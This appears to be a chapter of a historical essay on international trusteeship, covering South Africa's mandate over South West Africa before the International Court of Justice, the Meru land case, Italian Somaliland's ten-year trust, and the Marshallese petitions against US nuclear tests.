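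The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. In July 1950 the judges decided by twelve votes to two that the mandate still bound South Africa, which had to report to the UN and forward the inhabitants' petitions. Their main argument, which applies to any trustee, was that South Africa could not keep its powers under the mandate while dropping its duties. Its only authority over the territory came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, its right to govern had lapsed as well.

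The judges also held unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status on its own. But they decided by eight votes to six that South Africa had no legal duty to place the territory under UN trusteeship, because the UN Charter provided for this to be done by agreement, which required South Africa's consent. The opinion was only advisory, and although the General Assembly accepted it that December, South Africa did not.

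Opponents of apartheid therefore wanted a binding judgment, which the Security Council could enforce. Neither the people of South West Africa nor the General Assembly could ask for one, because only states can be parties to a case at the Court. But Article 7 of the mandate allowed any League member to take a dispute about the mandate's terms to court. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members, sued South Africa in 1960. They argued that apartheid broke South Africa's duty to "promote to the utmost" the inhabitants' well-being and progress, and that South Africa had also set up military bases and withheld reports and petitions.

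In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case. Years of written argument and more than eight months of hearings followed. On 18 July 1966 it rejected the claims without deciding whether apartheid broke the mandate, or even whether the mandate still existed.

The International Court of Justice (1966) divided the mandate's terms into two groups. "Conduct" provisions governed how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and "special interests" provisions gave rights directly to other states or their citizens. The majority held that individual states could enforce only the special interests provisions. South Africa had owed the conduct duties to the League, so Ethiopia and Liberia had no "legal right or interest" in them. In a Class C mandate, the special interests amounted to the freedom of missionaries to enter, travel and live in the territory, so a foreign government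 could have sued South Africa for excluding a missionary but not for mistreating the inhabitants.

The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, decided the case with his casting vote. He had been in the minority in 1962, according to Bishop's digest of the case. His side lost by one vote that year and won in 1966 because the bench had changed.

There is a reasonable case for the ruling. The League's designers had given supervision to the Council, and they might not have wanted fifty governments suing each mandatory over matters such as its school budget. American courts keep the general public from suing charities for a similar reason. But Article 7 covered disputes about any of the mandate's provisions, which is hard to reconcile with letting states go to court only about missionaries. The ruling also made most sense while the League existed, and by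 1966 the League, for which the Court reserved the right to complain, had been dissolved for twenty years.

Suppose a teacher in Windhoek had wanted to challenge apartheid in August 1966. According to the International Court of Justice's 1950 opinion, South Africa still had a legal duty to promote her well-being, but nobody could enforce it. She could write a petition, but South Africa refused to forward petitions to the UN. The General Assembly could condemn South Africa but not sue it. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued and lost. South Africa's parliament could have changed the law, but it answered to white voters, who mostly supported apartheid.

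Armed conflict began that month between South African forces and the South West Africa People's Organisation, the main independence movement, which had been preparing to fight before the judgment. In October the General Assembly voted 114 to 2 to end the mandate because South Africa had broken it. The decision matched Burke's principle that a badly abused trust should "totally cease". South Africa stayed in the territory, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal.

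The Council then asked the International Court of Justice about the legal consequences of South Africa's presence in Namibia. The Court's *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971) concluded by thirteen votes to two that South Africa must withdraw immediately. By eleven votes to four, it added that UN members had to treat the presence as illegal and avoid acts that implied otherwise. This gave other governments a way to act even if South Africa ignored the opinion, as it did. But in 1981 Britain, France and the United States vetoed compulsory sanctions.

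Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, almost forty years after the 1950 opinion. Independence followed a long war, a settlement between South Africa, Angola and Cuba, and a UN-supervised election.

The legal duty still made some difference. South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa (now Namibia) in 1946, but it never formally did because the mandate required international consent. Annexation might have delayed independence, judging by Walvis Bay, the country's only deep-water port. Britain annexed the port in the nineteenth century and it later passed to South Africa, so it was never part of the mandate. South Africa kept it for four years after the rest of Namibia became independent.

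### A renewal of empire, or a check on it?

In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), the legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that the mandates were a new form of colonial rule. The League, he writes, replaced the language of conquest with that of development and expertise, but peoples considered advanced still judged those considered backward. On this view, the questionnaires and reports helped build a science of colonial administration, and even independence could leave a country's economy under outside control.

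Much of the record fits Anghie's account. The Commission's members often wanted more intervention in people's lives. When New Zealand described a plan to give Samoan men land that they would lose if they failed to grow enough coconuts, one member, Merlin, approved, saying that no Polynesian had "any conception of the importance and dignity of work". Iraq's independence on British terms is also close to what Anghie describes. The League's approval made it harder for Samoans to be believed, because New Zealand could cite an international body that had examined and dismissed their complaints.

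The more favourable reading is that the mandates made rulers answer in public for what they had previously done in private. Pedersen supplies much of the evidence for this reading. She agrees that the system's founders designed it to preserve empire, but argues that it had unintended effects because it gave petitioners, German diplomats and African-American scholars a place to attack imperial rule and a standard to judge it by.

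The two readings are largely compatible, since a system can strengthen its rulers at first and embarrass them later. They differ most over how much the public argument helped the inhabitants. For a Samoan in 1928 it probably did more harm than good, because it ended in an official finding that his complaints were baseless. It helped Namibians a good deal, but mostly after 1960, when dozens of former colonies had joined the General Assembly. South Africa's basic duty to the inhabitants was the same in 1966 as in 1921, but in 1921 eight of the nine countries on the Commission had colonies of their own.

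## The UN Trusteeship System

The governments that drafted the UN Charter in 1945 kept the League's sacred trust and tried to improve its supervision. The people of a supervised territory could now complain directly to the United Nations and speak there in person, which the League had not let Olaf Nelson do for the Samoans in 1928. They still could not overrule the trustee.

### What the Charter added

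Most colonies stayed outside the trusteeship system. Chapter XI of the Charter covered about seventy of them, including Kenya and the Belgian Congo. Under it, their rulers recognised the inhabitants' interests as "paramount" and accepted a "sacred trust" to promote their well-being. But they had to send the UN only statistics and other technical information, and could withhold even those on security or constitutional grounds. The chapter does not mention petitions or independence.

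Chapter XII created a stricter system for trust territories. It was open to former mandates, territories taken from the defeated enemy, and any colony whose ruler volunteered it, though no government ever did. Britain, France and Belgium were willing to describe all their colonies as a sacred trust, but they accepted close supervision only in their former League mandates.

The UN Charter set "self-government or independence" as the goal for trust territories, which the League had never done for its Class B and C mandates. The choice between the two would depend on a territory's circumstances and its people's "freely expressed wishes", and the Charter set no deadline for reaching either.

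Each territory also had its own written agreement. The Charter left the terms to "the states directly concerned", subject to the General Assembly's approval, so the inhabitants were not a party because they were not a state. The government already in charge had a strong position in the negotiations because it usually wrote the first draft and could refuse to sign, as South Africa did. The agreement for Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, gave Britain "full powers of administration", as the Colonial Secretary, Oliver Lyttelton, reminded Parliament in 1952 (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 December 1952 vol 509 cc453-4*).

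The Charter was weaker than the Covenant in its limits on military use of the territories. The League had banned military bases in Class B mandates, but the Charter let the governing state, now called the administering authority, use a territory's facilities and volunteer troops for international security. It also allowed "strategic" areas under the Security Council, an exception made for the Pacific islands where the United States tested nuclear weapons.

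A new Trusteeship Council supervised the other territories under the General Assembly. According to the United Nations, half its members administered trust territories and half did not. The members were governments, whereas members of the League's Mandates Commission had served as individuals. This made the Council harder to dismiss as a group of academics, but its delegates voted as their governments instructed.

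The Council wrote a detailed questionnaire, which each administering authority answered in an annual report. The UN Charter also allowed the Council to examine petitions and send missions to the territories "at times agreed upon with the administering authority". Petitioners could write directly to the UN, so they no longer had to submit a complaint to the official it concerned. The Council could question the administering authority about the reports, petitions and missions, but it could only recommend remedies.

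### The Meru land case

The Meru, a people of perhaps 25,000 to 38,000, lived on the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika. German settlers had taken much of the land below them before the First World War, and in 1929–30 the Meru bought back two farms at Ngare Nanyuki. After the Second World War a British judge, Mark Wilson, recommended turning the surrounding area into a single block of European cattle ranches, which meant moving the Meru off those farms.

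The best independent account is an August 1953 letter from an observer living nearby, which survives in CIA's *Meru* (1953). The plan's terms looked generous. The government would give the tribe about 11,000 acres of European-held land and an area called Kingori, where it laid a nine-and-a-half-mile water pipeline. It also offered compensation, free transport and a year without taxes. But the plan assumed that Africans could not ranch to European standards, although the Meru nearby grew coffee as well as their European neighbours did. Local officials told the observer that a group of settlers had thought of the plan.

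The Meru Citizens' Union petitioned the UN in August 1951 to stop the move. Fenner Brockway, a Labour MP, said that a UN visiting mission had also advised against eviction because of African opposition (Hansard's *HC Deb 16 July 1952 vol 503 cc2144-5* (1952)). Britain did not wait for the Council to consider the petition. Between 17 November and 12 December, officials cleared the two farms, impounded the livestock and destroyed almost 500 huts.

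Britain sent its written answer on 22 December. It asked the Council to take no action and defended the plan to move "the people at present living in the Ngare-Nanyuki area", according to UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952). Those people had already been homeless for at least ten days. Officials may have drafted the answer earlier and forgotten to update it, but the trustee's formal account was out of date on the most important fact in the case, and the petitioners had to correct it.

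The Council heard the case in June and July 1952. Kirilo Japhet, the union's secretary, and Earle Seaton, a lawyer practising in nearby Moshi, spoke for the Meru. Sir Alan Burns, the Council's president at its previous session, spoke for Britain. By eight votes to one, with two abstentions, the Council regretted the forcible eviction and urged generous compensation. It said that in future Britain should not move settled African communities without "a clear expression of the collective consent". But it did not ask Britain to return the land to the Meru, who had given no such consent. Instead, it recommended a more intensive "educational campaign" to convince them that moving was desirable.

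Japhet and Seaton then took the complaint to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where every UN member had a vote and the administering states were a small minority. The UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 287th Meeting* (1952) records their questioning in New York on 1 December. A Yugoslav delegate asked whether any body in Tanganyika could protect the inhabitants' legal rights. Japhet replied that there were courts, but that they could not have intervened because the government had passed a special law for the eviction. A Pakistani delegate asked whether the law allowed the government to dispossess landowners. Japhet answered that the governor was "legal trustee" of all African land and therefore owned it. He added that Africans knew only that the land could simply be taken away.

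Ruth was the legal owner of Leo's money too, but she could not have given it to a neighbour on the ground that he would invest it better. The governor of Tanganyika was doing something close to that by arranging for thirteen European ranchers to receive the land.

Britain's delegate, William Mathieson, answered that his government was responsible for eight million people, not only the few who had to move. He criticised the "stubborn conservatism" of a small group and said that Britain was trying to build a nation. He considered the number of ranchers irrelevant because ranching needed money and skill more than people. He also quoted a European, an Indian and an African member of Tanganyika's legislature who supported the government. The governor nominated all such members at the time, so their support was weak evidence of African opinion.

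Mathieson's general point is hard to dismiss, since governments everywhere sometimes take land for roads or houses over the owners' objections. But owners in Britain could vote against a government that did this. The Meru had no such vote and had to rely on the government's own view of the public interest, which favoured the group with the most influence over the government.

The two sides also disagreed about basic facts. The petitioners said that 3,000 people had lost 78,000 acres, while the government counted about 1,500 people and 5,800 acres. The figures differed partly because the government counted only the two farms, while Japhet meant the whole area closed to the Meru. The observer still thought the petitioners had seriously exaggerated, and he rejected as false a claim that 64 people had died. He personally saw little difference between the farms and Kingori. The UN delegates had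 no way to settle such questions from New York.

The Fourth Committee voted 32 to 17, with three abstentions, to invite Britain to return the land at once. To pass in the full Assembly, the resolution needed the support of two-thirds of those voting. It fell four votes short on 21 December, with 28 countries in favour, 20 against, and ten abstaining. The UN General Assembly's *Plenary Meeting* (1952) lists each country's vote, and the six UN members that administered trust territories all voted against. Had those six abstained because of their conflict of interest, the vote would have been 28 to 14, exactly the two-thirds required.

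The Assembly then voted on a milder text, which regretted the eviction and proposed an experimental farm where the Meru could learn modern ranching. The vote tied 21 to 21. Guatemala had argued that passing no resolution would be better than passing one that accepted the eviction. The Dutch delegate complained that supporters of the stronger text had left the Meru with nothing.

A few more votes might not have helped, because Britain had already said it would not carry out a resolution to return the land. Its minister, Selwyn Lloyd, said of the Assembly's resolutions, "We are under no obligation to obey them." Sweden's delegate thought adopting a resolution Britain would ignore could do more harm than good.

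Japhet returned to the Trusteeship Council in July 1953 and asked its members "what to tell my people". The Council noted his statement and adjourned. Only one evicted Meru had claimed compensation by then, and just 21 families had moved directly to Kingori.

The Meru did win political concessions at home. To calm them, the government set up a committee to write a new tribal constitution and let the Citizens' Union nominate 16 of its 18 members. On 25 July 1953 the Meru elected a chief by secret ballot for the first time. The observer thought the UN hearings had mostly made things worse by raising hopes and hardening both sides' positions. That seems right about the land, but the government might have conceded much less in politics if the Meru had kept quiet.

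The case mattered more outside Meru. *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics*, in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen, describes how Japhet later worked with leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, the forerunner of the party that won independence. The article also mentions a UN resolution in favour of the Meru, although only the committee had voted for one. The historian Thomas Spear, quoted in nTZ.info's *Meru Land Case*, wrote that the case "rang the death knell for colonialism in Tanzania". That may be too strong, but many Tanganyikans could conclude from the case that a trustee's promises were a poor substitute for self-government.

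### Somalia's ten years

Italy lost its African colonies in the Second World War, and the great powers could not agree what to do with them. In November 1949 the General Assembly returned the southern part of Somalia to Italy, but only for ten years. The territory would then become an independent state (Trunji, 2018, *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution*). None of the other ten trust territories began with a deadline.

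The Somali Youth League, the largest nationalist party, opposed Italian administration. Philip Jessup, an American diplomat, argued that a largely pastoral people could hardly be expected to judge the best route to their own independence. He was relying on the second premise of the trustee argument, that the beneficiaries cannot safely manage what is held in trust for them. According to the UN Trusteeship Council, the committee that drafted the agreement could hear Somali parties if they asked. However, the agreement was between Italy and the UN.

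The Assembly also created an advisory council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, based in Mogadishu, the capital. Ordinary visiting missions came every few years, but this council was there throughout and could see what the Italian administration was doing. Its member states joined the debates in New York whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed Somali reports or petitions (UN Trusteeship Council (1952)).

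The ten years began when the UN General Assembly approved the *Trusteeship Agreement for the Territory of Somaliland under Italian Administration* in December 1950. From then on, Italy could argue about how to prepare Somalia but not about whether Somalis were ready. Somalis elected a legislature in 1956 and formed a government under Abdullahi Issa. As Trunji notes, the agreement did not specify who should write a constitution, but the administration started drafting one so that it would be ready in time.

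Issa had earlier represented the Somali Youth League at the UN. In December 1952, during the same Assembly debate as the Meru vote, the French delegate complained that encouraging Issa might delay Somalia's progress, but acknowledged that the territory was due to become independent within eight years. Because the date was settled, the Italians had a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would soon govern the country.

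In December 1959 the Assembly brought the date forward five months, to 1 July 1960, according to Daljir's *The Process that Resulted in the Union*. Neighbouring British Somaliland was a protectorate with no deadline of its own, but its politicians wanted to join the new state on its first day, so Britain hurried to make the territory independent on 26 June. The two united five days later.

A serious objection to a fixed date is that it can arrive before the country is ready. Somalia became independent with few graduates, no agreed way to write its language, a budget that needed foreign aid and a disputed border with Ethiopia. Its army seized power in 1969. But soldiers also seized power in Ghana, Nigeria and Togo, which had no ten-year timetable. Extra time would have helped Somalia only if Italy had used it well, and Italy would have had less reason to do so without a deadline.

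Somalia probably got a date for Italy to leave because Italy did not yet control the territory. Britain already held Tanganyika and could refuse an agreement it disliked, whereas Italy had to accept the Assembly's terms or stay out. Similarly, California and Delaware got their concessions from OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted them not to oppose its restructuring. A trustee is most likely to accept limits, including a date for leaving, before it has control or when it needs somebody's permission.

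### How the eleven trusts ended

Every trust territory eventually became independent, joined another state or became self-governing.

| Territory | Administering authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | Joined Ghana, 1957 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independent, 1960 |
| French Togoland | France | Independent as Togo, 1960 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independent, 1960, then joined British Somaliland |
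| British Cameroons | Britain | Split between Nigeria and Cameroon, 1961 |
| Tanganyika | Britain | Independent, 1961 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independent, 1962 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independent as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Nauru | Australia, for itself, Britain and New Zealand | Independent, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Independent as part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Three states in free association with the United States and one US commonwealth, 1986–1994 |

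The UN Trusteeship System has a much better record than the League's mandate system. South Africa kept South West Africa out of the trusteeship system, and the territory did not become independent until 1990.

In several territories the inhabitants voted under UN supervision on how the trusteeship would end, a choice the League of Nations had never offered them. Western Samoa's 1961 plebiscite was the most straightforward. All adults could vote, although normally only holders of chiefly titles elected most of the legislature. A large majority voted for independence.

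Elsewhere the outcome depended heavily on how votes were counted and which options were offered. In 1956 about 58% of voters in British Togoland chose to join the neighbouring Gold Coast, soon to become Ghana. Most voters in the south of the territory did not, but they were outvoted because the territory was counted as a whole. In 1961 people in the British Cameroons could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not to form a separate state. The north chose Nigeria and the south chose Cameroon, where many English-speakers now want independence.

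Cameroon complained to the International Court of Justice about how Britain had run the Northern Cameroons. In 1963 the judges declined to rule because the trust had already ended and they thought a judgment could have no practical effect. A beneficiary could therefore lose its chance of a remedy when the trust ended, even if the trustee had broken its duties.

### Did supervision make a difference?

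Nearly every other colony in Africa also became independent around this time, so the trust territories might have gained independence without the UN's help. They can be roughly compared with their neighbours.

If UN supervision brought independence forward, it was usually not by much. Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent ten months before Uganda and two years before Kenya, British colonies without UN supervision. Kenya had far more European settlers and had just been through a war, which probably explains much of its delay. The French Cameroons and Togoland became independent only months before most of France's other African colonies. Ruanda-Urundi became independent two years after the Belgian Congo, an ordinary colony. In the Pacific, Western Samoa became independent eight years before Fiji, but Samoans had also been demanding self-government for decades.

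The UN's own expectations were also cautious. In 1954, a visiting mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to setting a timetable and thought this one was much too fast. Tanganyika became independent seven years after the mission, because Julius Nyerere's party had won overwhelming support and Britain no longer wanted to resist it.

Historians who stress power politics would not find this surprising. *The Imperialism of Decolonization* (1994), by Wm. Roger Louis and Ronald Robinson, explains the end of Britain's empire largely through British and American Cold War strategy. On their account, governments gave up formal rule when they could keep enough influence without it, and a committee's recommendations would have played a fairly small part in that decision.

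The French Cameroons is the strongest case for the sceptics. Ruben Um Nyobé, leader of the Union des populations du Cameroun, spoke to the Fourth Committee in December 1952, the same month as Japhet. The French delegate told the Assembly that such hearings supported an extremist party. France banned the party in 1955, and troops under French command killed Um Nyobé in 1958. Cameroonians sent the UN thousands of petitions. A 2012 article by the historian Meredith Terretta takes its title from the complaint that "we had been fooled" into thinking the UN watched over the whole world.

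The political scientist Neta Crawford gives ideas more credit, arguing in *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002) that ethical arguments gradually made colonial rule indefensible, and that the mandates and trusteeship helped by making rulers justify themselves in public. Spear's verdict on the Meru case fits this view, since Japhet's hearing gave other Tanganyikans a reason to organise. Nyerere also spoke at the UN, in 1955 and 1956, which made it harder for Britain to dismiss him as a local agitator.

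Western Samoa is better evidence that the system could change policy directly. Its leaders petitioned for self-government in 1946, before the trusteeship agreement took effect, and the UN sent a mission the next year. New Zealand then gave Samoans a majority in a new legislature. But New Zealand's Labour government was already sympathetic, so the mission was helping a willing trustee. In Tanganyika, by contrast, the mission reported African opposition to an eviction, but Britain carried it out anyway.

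The two explanations are compatible. Independence movements supplied most of the pressure, and the UN gave them a forum and a written goal to cite. This helped movements with support at home much more than it helped 1,500 farmers who wanted their land back quickly. Petitioners also gained more votes as former colonies joined the UN, and in December 1960 the General Assembly issued a declaration against colonial rule everywhere.

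### A council with nothing left to supervise

Palau, the last part of the Pacific Islands territory, became independent on 1 October 1994. The Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later because it had no territories left to supervise.

In 1995 the Commission on Global Governance, an independent group of politicians and experts, proposed giving the Trusteeship Council a new role, looking after the global commons, such as the atmosphere and the high seas, which belong to no single country. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, made a similar proposal in 1997. In 2021 António Guterres, a later secretary-general, suggested turning the council into a body that would speak for future generations.

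These proposals would give the Council a harder job than its old one. Japhet could fly to New York and say that the government had burned his people's houses, but the atmosphere and people born in 2150 can't correct a misleading report. Somebody else would have to complain for them, and the Council would need a rule for deciding who. It would also have to decide which government to question, because nearly two hundred governments share responsibility for the atmosphere and each can blame the others, whereas Britain was clearly responsible for Tanganyika.

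By 2005 Annan had changed his mind and proposed abolishing the Council, and world leaders agreed that September. But abolishing it requires a Charter amendment ratified by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Members have not made this change, and the Council still meets about every two years to elect a president and a vice-president.

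## The Pacific Islands trust and the nuclear tests

In the August 1945 broadcast in which he called for trustees of the atomic bomb, President Truman also said that the United States wanted no territory from the war. According to the State Department, he added that it would acquire any bases its military experts thought essential. Many of the sites they wanted were in Micronesia, a group of Pacific islands that Japan had held under a League of Nations mandate and American forces had just captured. The armed services wanted to annex the islands, while other officials preferred to place them under the new UN trusteeship system. Truman chose a trusteeship that gave the United States military rights, the only "strategic" trust the UN ever created.

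### Terms drafted by the trustee

Articles 82 and 83 of the UN Charter allow a trusteeship agreement to designate all or part of a territory as strategic. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, then supervises that area in place of the General Assembly.

The United States wrote the terms of the trusteeship agreement and sent them to the UN Security Council in February 1947. The Council's *Trusteeship of Strategic Areas* (1947) records that India and New Zealand could join the discussion but not vote. No islander took part, and there is no sign that the United States had consulted any beforehand. The Council, including the Soviet Union, approved the agreement unanimously on 2 April.

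Article 6 of the UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947) required the United States to protect the inhabitants' health and to guard them "against the loss of their lands and resources". Article 5 entitled it to build bases and fortifications and to station troops. Under Article 13 it could close any area for security reasons and decide how far UN supervision through reports, petitions and visits applied there. Article 15 barred changing or ending the agreement without American consent.

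The agreement has no rule for what happens when Article 5 conflicts with Article 6, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. It was as if Ruth had written Ana's will and given herself the right to store explosives in Leo's house and lock the rooms where she kept them.

In practice the Security Council left most of the supervision to the Trusteeship Council, so the islanders could send petitions to New York as the Meru had done.

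### From Bikini to Bravo

The nuclear tests began before the trust was established. In February 1946 the American military governor, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 people of Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, to leave temporarily so that the United States could test bombs "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars". They agreed, but Truman had already approved the site in January, and it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused.

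The US Navy moved the people of Bikini to Rongerik, where they nearly starved, then to a camp on Kwajalein, and in late 1948 to Kili, a small island that has no lagoon and is cut off by heavy surf for months each year. In December 1947, five months after the trust took effect, the navy also moved the people of Enewetak to make room for more nuclear tests.

The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, all but two of them under the trust. The largest was Bravo, at Bikini on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected about six megatons and got nearly fifteen, roughly a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. American ships and aircraft first evacuated 28 servicemen from a nearby weather station, then reached Rongelap about two days after the explosion and Utirik a day later.

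In *A.P. Story on Marshallese Natives*, Southwick (1954) circulated a series of Associated Press drafts inside the Atomic Energy Commission for review. The drafts counted 82 people from Rongelap and 154 from Utirik. Nearly everyone from Rongelap had suffered some injury. The reporter thought the Americans had given them excellent care once they were off the islands. But Maynard Neas, the acting district administrator, told him that the people running the tests should have given the islanders enough warning to protect themselves, and that to his knowledge they had not.

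### The petition of April 1954

Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools in the Marshalls, was on a ship at Kwajalein that morning and felt it shake. He began planning a protest on the voyage home. He and another teacher, Atlan Anien, worked on it for almost a month, collecting other people's ideas and redrafting. Heine thought the draft used the word "dangers" too often, so he looked in a dictionary and chose "lethal". According to Southwick's file, they hid the work from American colleagues to keep those colleagues out of trouble.

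Eleven members of a standing committee of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other people signed the petition, out of a population of about 11,000. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954) reproduces the text. The petitioners began by accepting their trustee, writing that apart from this complaint they had found the American administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". The praise was probably sincere, since Heine said that the Japanese had killed many Marshallese near the end of their rule.

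They described burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts, but wrote as much about land. They called it "the very life of the people" and said there was very little of it. Japan had taken the best parts of six atolls for its defences, and the United States was keeping Kwajalein, Bikini and Enewetak. Everybody was wondering "Where next?" now that Rongelap and Utirik were radioactive.

They first asked for all the tests to stop immediately. If the tests had to continue "for the eventual well being of all the people of this world" and could not be moved elsewhere, they asked the United States to take people and their valuables to safety before each explosion, teach everyone basic precautions, set aside enough money for lost land and houses, and train Marshallese medical workers to recognise the dangers. They pointed out that the people of Rongelap would have been much safer if they had known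 not to drink the water.

The petition was shrewd, because a government that refused the first request would find it embarrassing to refuse the second. But the petitioners had also accepted that the good of the whole world could outweigh their own, and had not specified who would decide whether it did, which left the decision to the United States.

### How Washington prepared its answer

The Atomic Energy Commission and the departments of Defense, Interior and State approved the government's draft reply, which appears in the State Department's *Marshallese Petition* (1954). The draft expressed regret, called the petitioners' suggestions "eminently reasonable and valuable", and promised to return displaced people to their original homes without financial loss. It also assured the petitioners that there was no medical reason to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health. Donkin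 (1954), on the commission's staff, noticed that an earlier draft did not answer the complaint about how the United States had treated the people of Bikini and Enewetak. Officials revised the reply substantially before publishing it on 14 May.

The medical assurance may have been an honest mistake, but it was a serious one. From 1963 doctors found thyroid tumours in people from Rongelap, especially those who had been small children in 1954. Lekoj Anjain, the son of Rongelap's magistrate, was one year old when the ash fell and died of leukaemia at nineteen.

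Officials also tried to keep the matter quiet. Murphy (1954), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Mission at the United Nations*, agreed that the Security Council, which was formally in charge of the trust, should get no special notice of the petition. This followed precedent, since earlier petitions had reached the Council only in an annual report. Frank Midkiff, the American high commissioner for the islands, suggested that the petitioners tell the US ambassador they were sure everything necessary was being done for their welfare. Heine declined, and told the Associated Press, "Some people think we are naive children of the tropics."

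The State Department had told the Marshallese that it had no money to send a representative to New York that year, but after the petition it paid for Heine to come as a member of the American delegation. According to Bugher, in *Consideration by the United Nations Trusteeship Council*, including him in the delegation was the only way to pay for his travel, and the chief delegate, Mason Sears, made clear that Heine could express his own opinions. In *Press Release #1932* (Sears, Midkiff and Heine, 1954), Heine politely observed that New York had banned firecrackers on the Fourth of July, and he called the hydrogen bomb a "super-firecracker" that needed super-safety rules.

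Sears told reporters that the right to test was not at issue. He argued that the UN had known in 1947 that the United States had already tested bombs in the islands, so the power to close areas must have been meant to cover more tests. The argument was reasonable, but the Department's own lawyers were less sure of it. Meeker (1954), in *Reference of Legal Questions re Marshall Islands Nuclear Tests to ICJ*, advised that the American position was "not invincible" and that officials should make every effort to keep the question from reaching the International Court of Justice.

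### Three resolutions

In July 1954, the Trusteeship Council considered three draft resolutions. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to stop the tests in the territory. India wanted the tests halted while the International Court of Justice advised on whether they were legal. Belgium, Britain and France proposed that if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace and security, it should take the precautions the petitioners had requested.

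India's delegate had identified the weakest part of the American case. Syria's delegate supported him, saying a court could decide the legal question without relying only on politics. The Soviet delegate attacked American rule at length, and some of his facts about Bikini were right. But his own government was testing hydrogen weapons and would have gained from an American halt, so Sears could easily dismiss him as a propagandist. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands*, Sears added that nobody had suffered serious injury and that the tests had destroyed only two "sandpits".

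| Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet: stop the tests | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Indian: ask the Court, and halt meanwhile | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Belgian, British and French: continue with precautions | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Gerig reports these Council votes in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests* (the figures for India's draft are for its main paragraphs). The United States voted each time, but its vote alone did not change any result. The votes of the six members that governed trust territories mattered more. All six voted against asking the Court. Without them, India's main paragraphs would have passed by two votes to one, and the resolution allowing more tests would have tied.

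India could still have taken its proposal to the General Assembly, where those six had far less weight. State Department officials prepared for this in *India's Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, a position paper for the American delegation. They did not want to stifle debate, because they thought that would annoy even friendly governments. But they asked those governments to help defeat any request to the Court, because they thought the tests had to go on and did not want the United States to be seen defying even an advisory opinion. India did not raise the matter at that session, and the Court never ruled on it.

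The islanders did not get their first request, but they got a promise on the second, which the United States accepted. Three more bombs had gone off in the about three weeks after Heine posted the petition, and another fifty followed in 1956 and 1958.

### The second petition

In March 1956 the Marshallese committee learned that the tests would soon resume, and gave a second petition to a UN mission visiting the islands. The committee repeated both requests from 1954 and acknowledged that the United States had met the second "to some degree", with good housing and excellent medical care for the Rongelap people. But the Rongelap people were still in exile, and nobody had paid Bikini's people for their land in the ten years since they had left home.

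McCool (1956) circulated the draft American answer within the Atomic Energy Commission in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions*. The draft included real improvements, such as more weather stations, radiation monitors on sixteen islands and an evacuation plan. In it, American officials also conceded that the Marshallese had cause for dissatisfaction over their land. On the first request, they used the petitioners' own phrase to say that more tests were necessary for the eventual well-being of everyone in the world. They assured the Council that America was exercising its trust responsibly, "conditioned only by its broader responsibility for world peace and security".

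That was a very large condition, much like the second half of Lugard's "dual mandate". A private trustee may not sacrifice the beneficiary to a cause, however good. The Council backed the United States by nine votes to four.

Later that year the United States gave the Bikinians $25,000 in cash and a $300,000 trust fund for the use of their atoll. According to a later Marshallese account, the authorities suspended Heine from his post in retaliation for the second petition, a punishment other petitioners would have noticed. He still became the first Micronesian to run one of the territory's districts, in the 1960s.

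UN scrutiny eventually helped keep new tests out of the islands. In October 1961, when the United States was considering a return to Enewetak, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked the Atomic Energy Commission to look elsewhere. In *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg, October 29*, Rusk worried that America would be accused of sparing its own people by exposing "our Asian wards". He also feared that the International Court might order a halt, and that angry islanders might one day vote against close ties with the United States. The next year's Pacific tests took place around Johnston Atoll, an American possession, and Christmas Island, part of an ordinary British colony outside the Trusteeship Council's oversight.

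### Courts, a compact and a tribunal

The islanders' first important success in court came under an American environmental law and had little to do with the trust. In 1972 the people of Enewetak sued to stop the US Air Force from setting off large conventional explosions on their atoll. A federal judge in Hawaii halted the project because the Air Force had not complied with the law, which he held applied in the territory.

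President Johnson announced in 1968 that Bikini's people could go home, and some families did. The Bikinians sued in 1975 for a proper radiation survey, and in 1978 the government moved out those who had returned because they were absorbing too much radioactive caesium from local food. In 1981 their lawyer took their case to the Trusteeship Council (Weisgall 1981, *Statement of Jonathan M. Weisgall*), and they sued the United States for $450 million. Claims by other Marshallese raised the total to about $5 billion.

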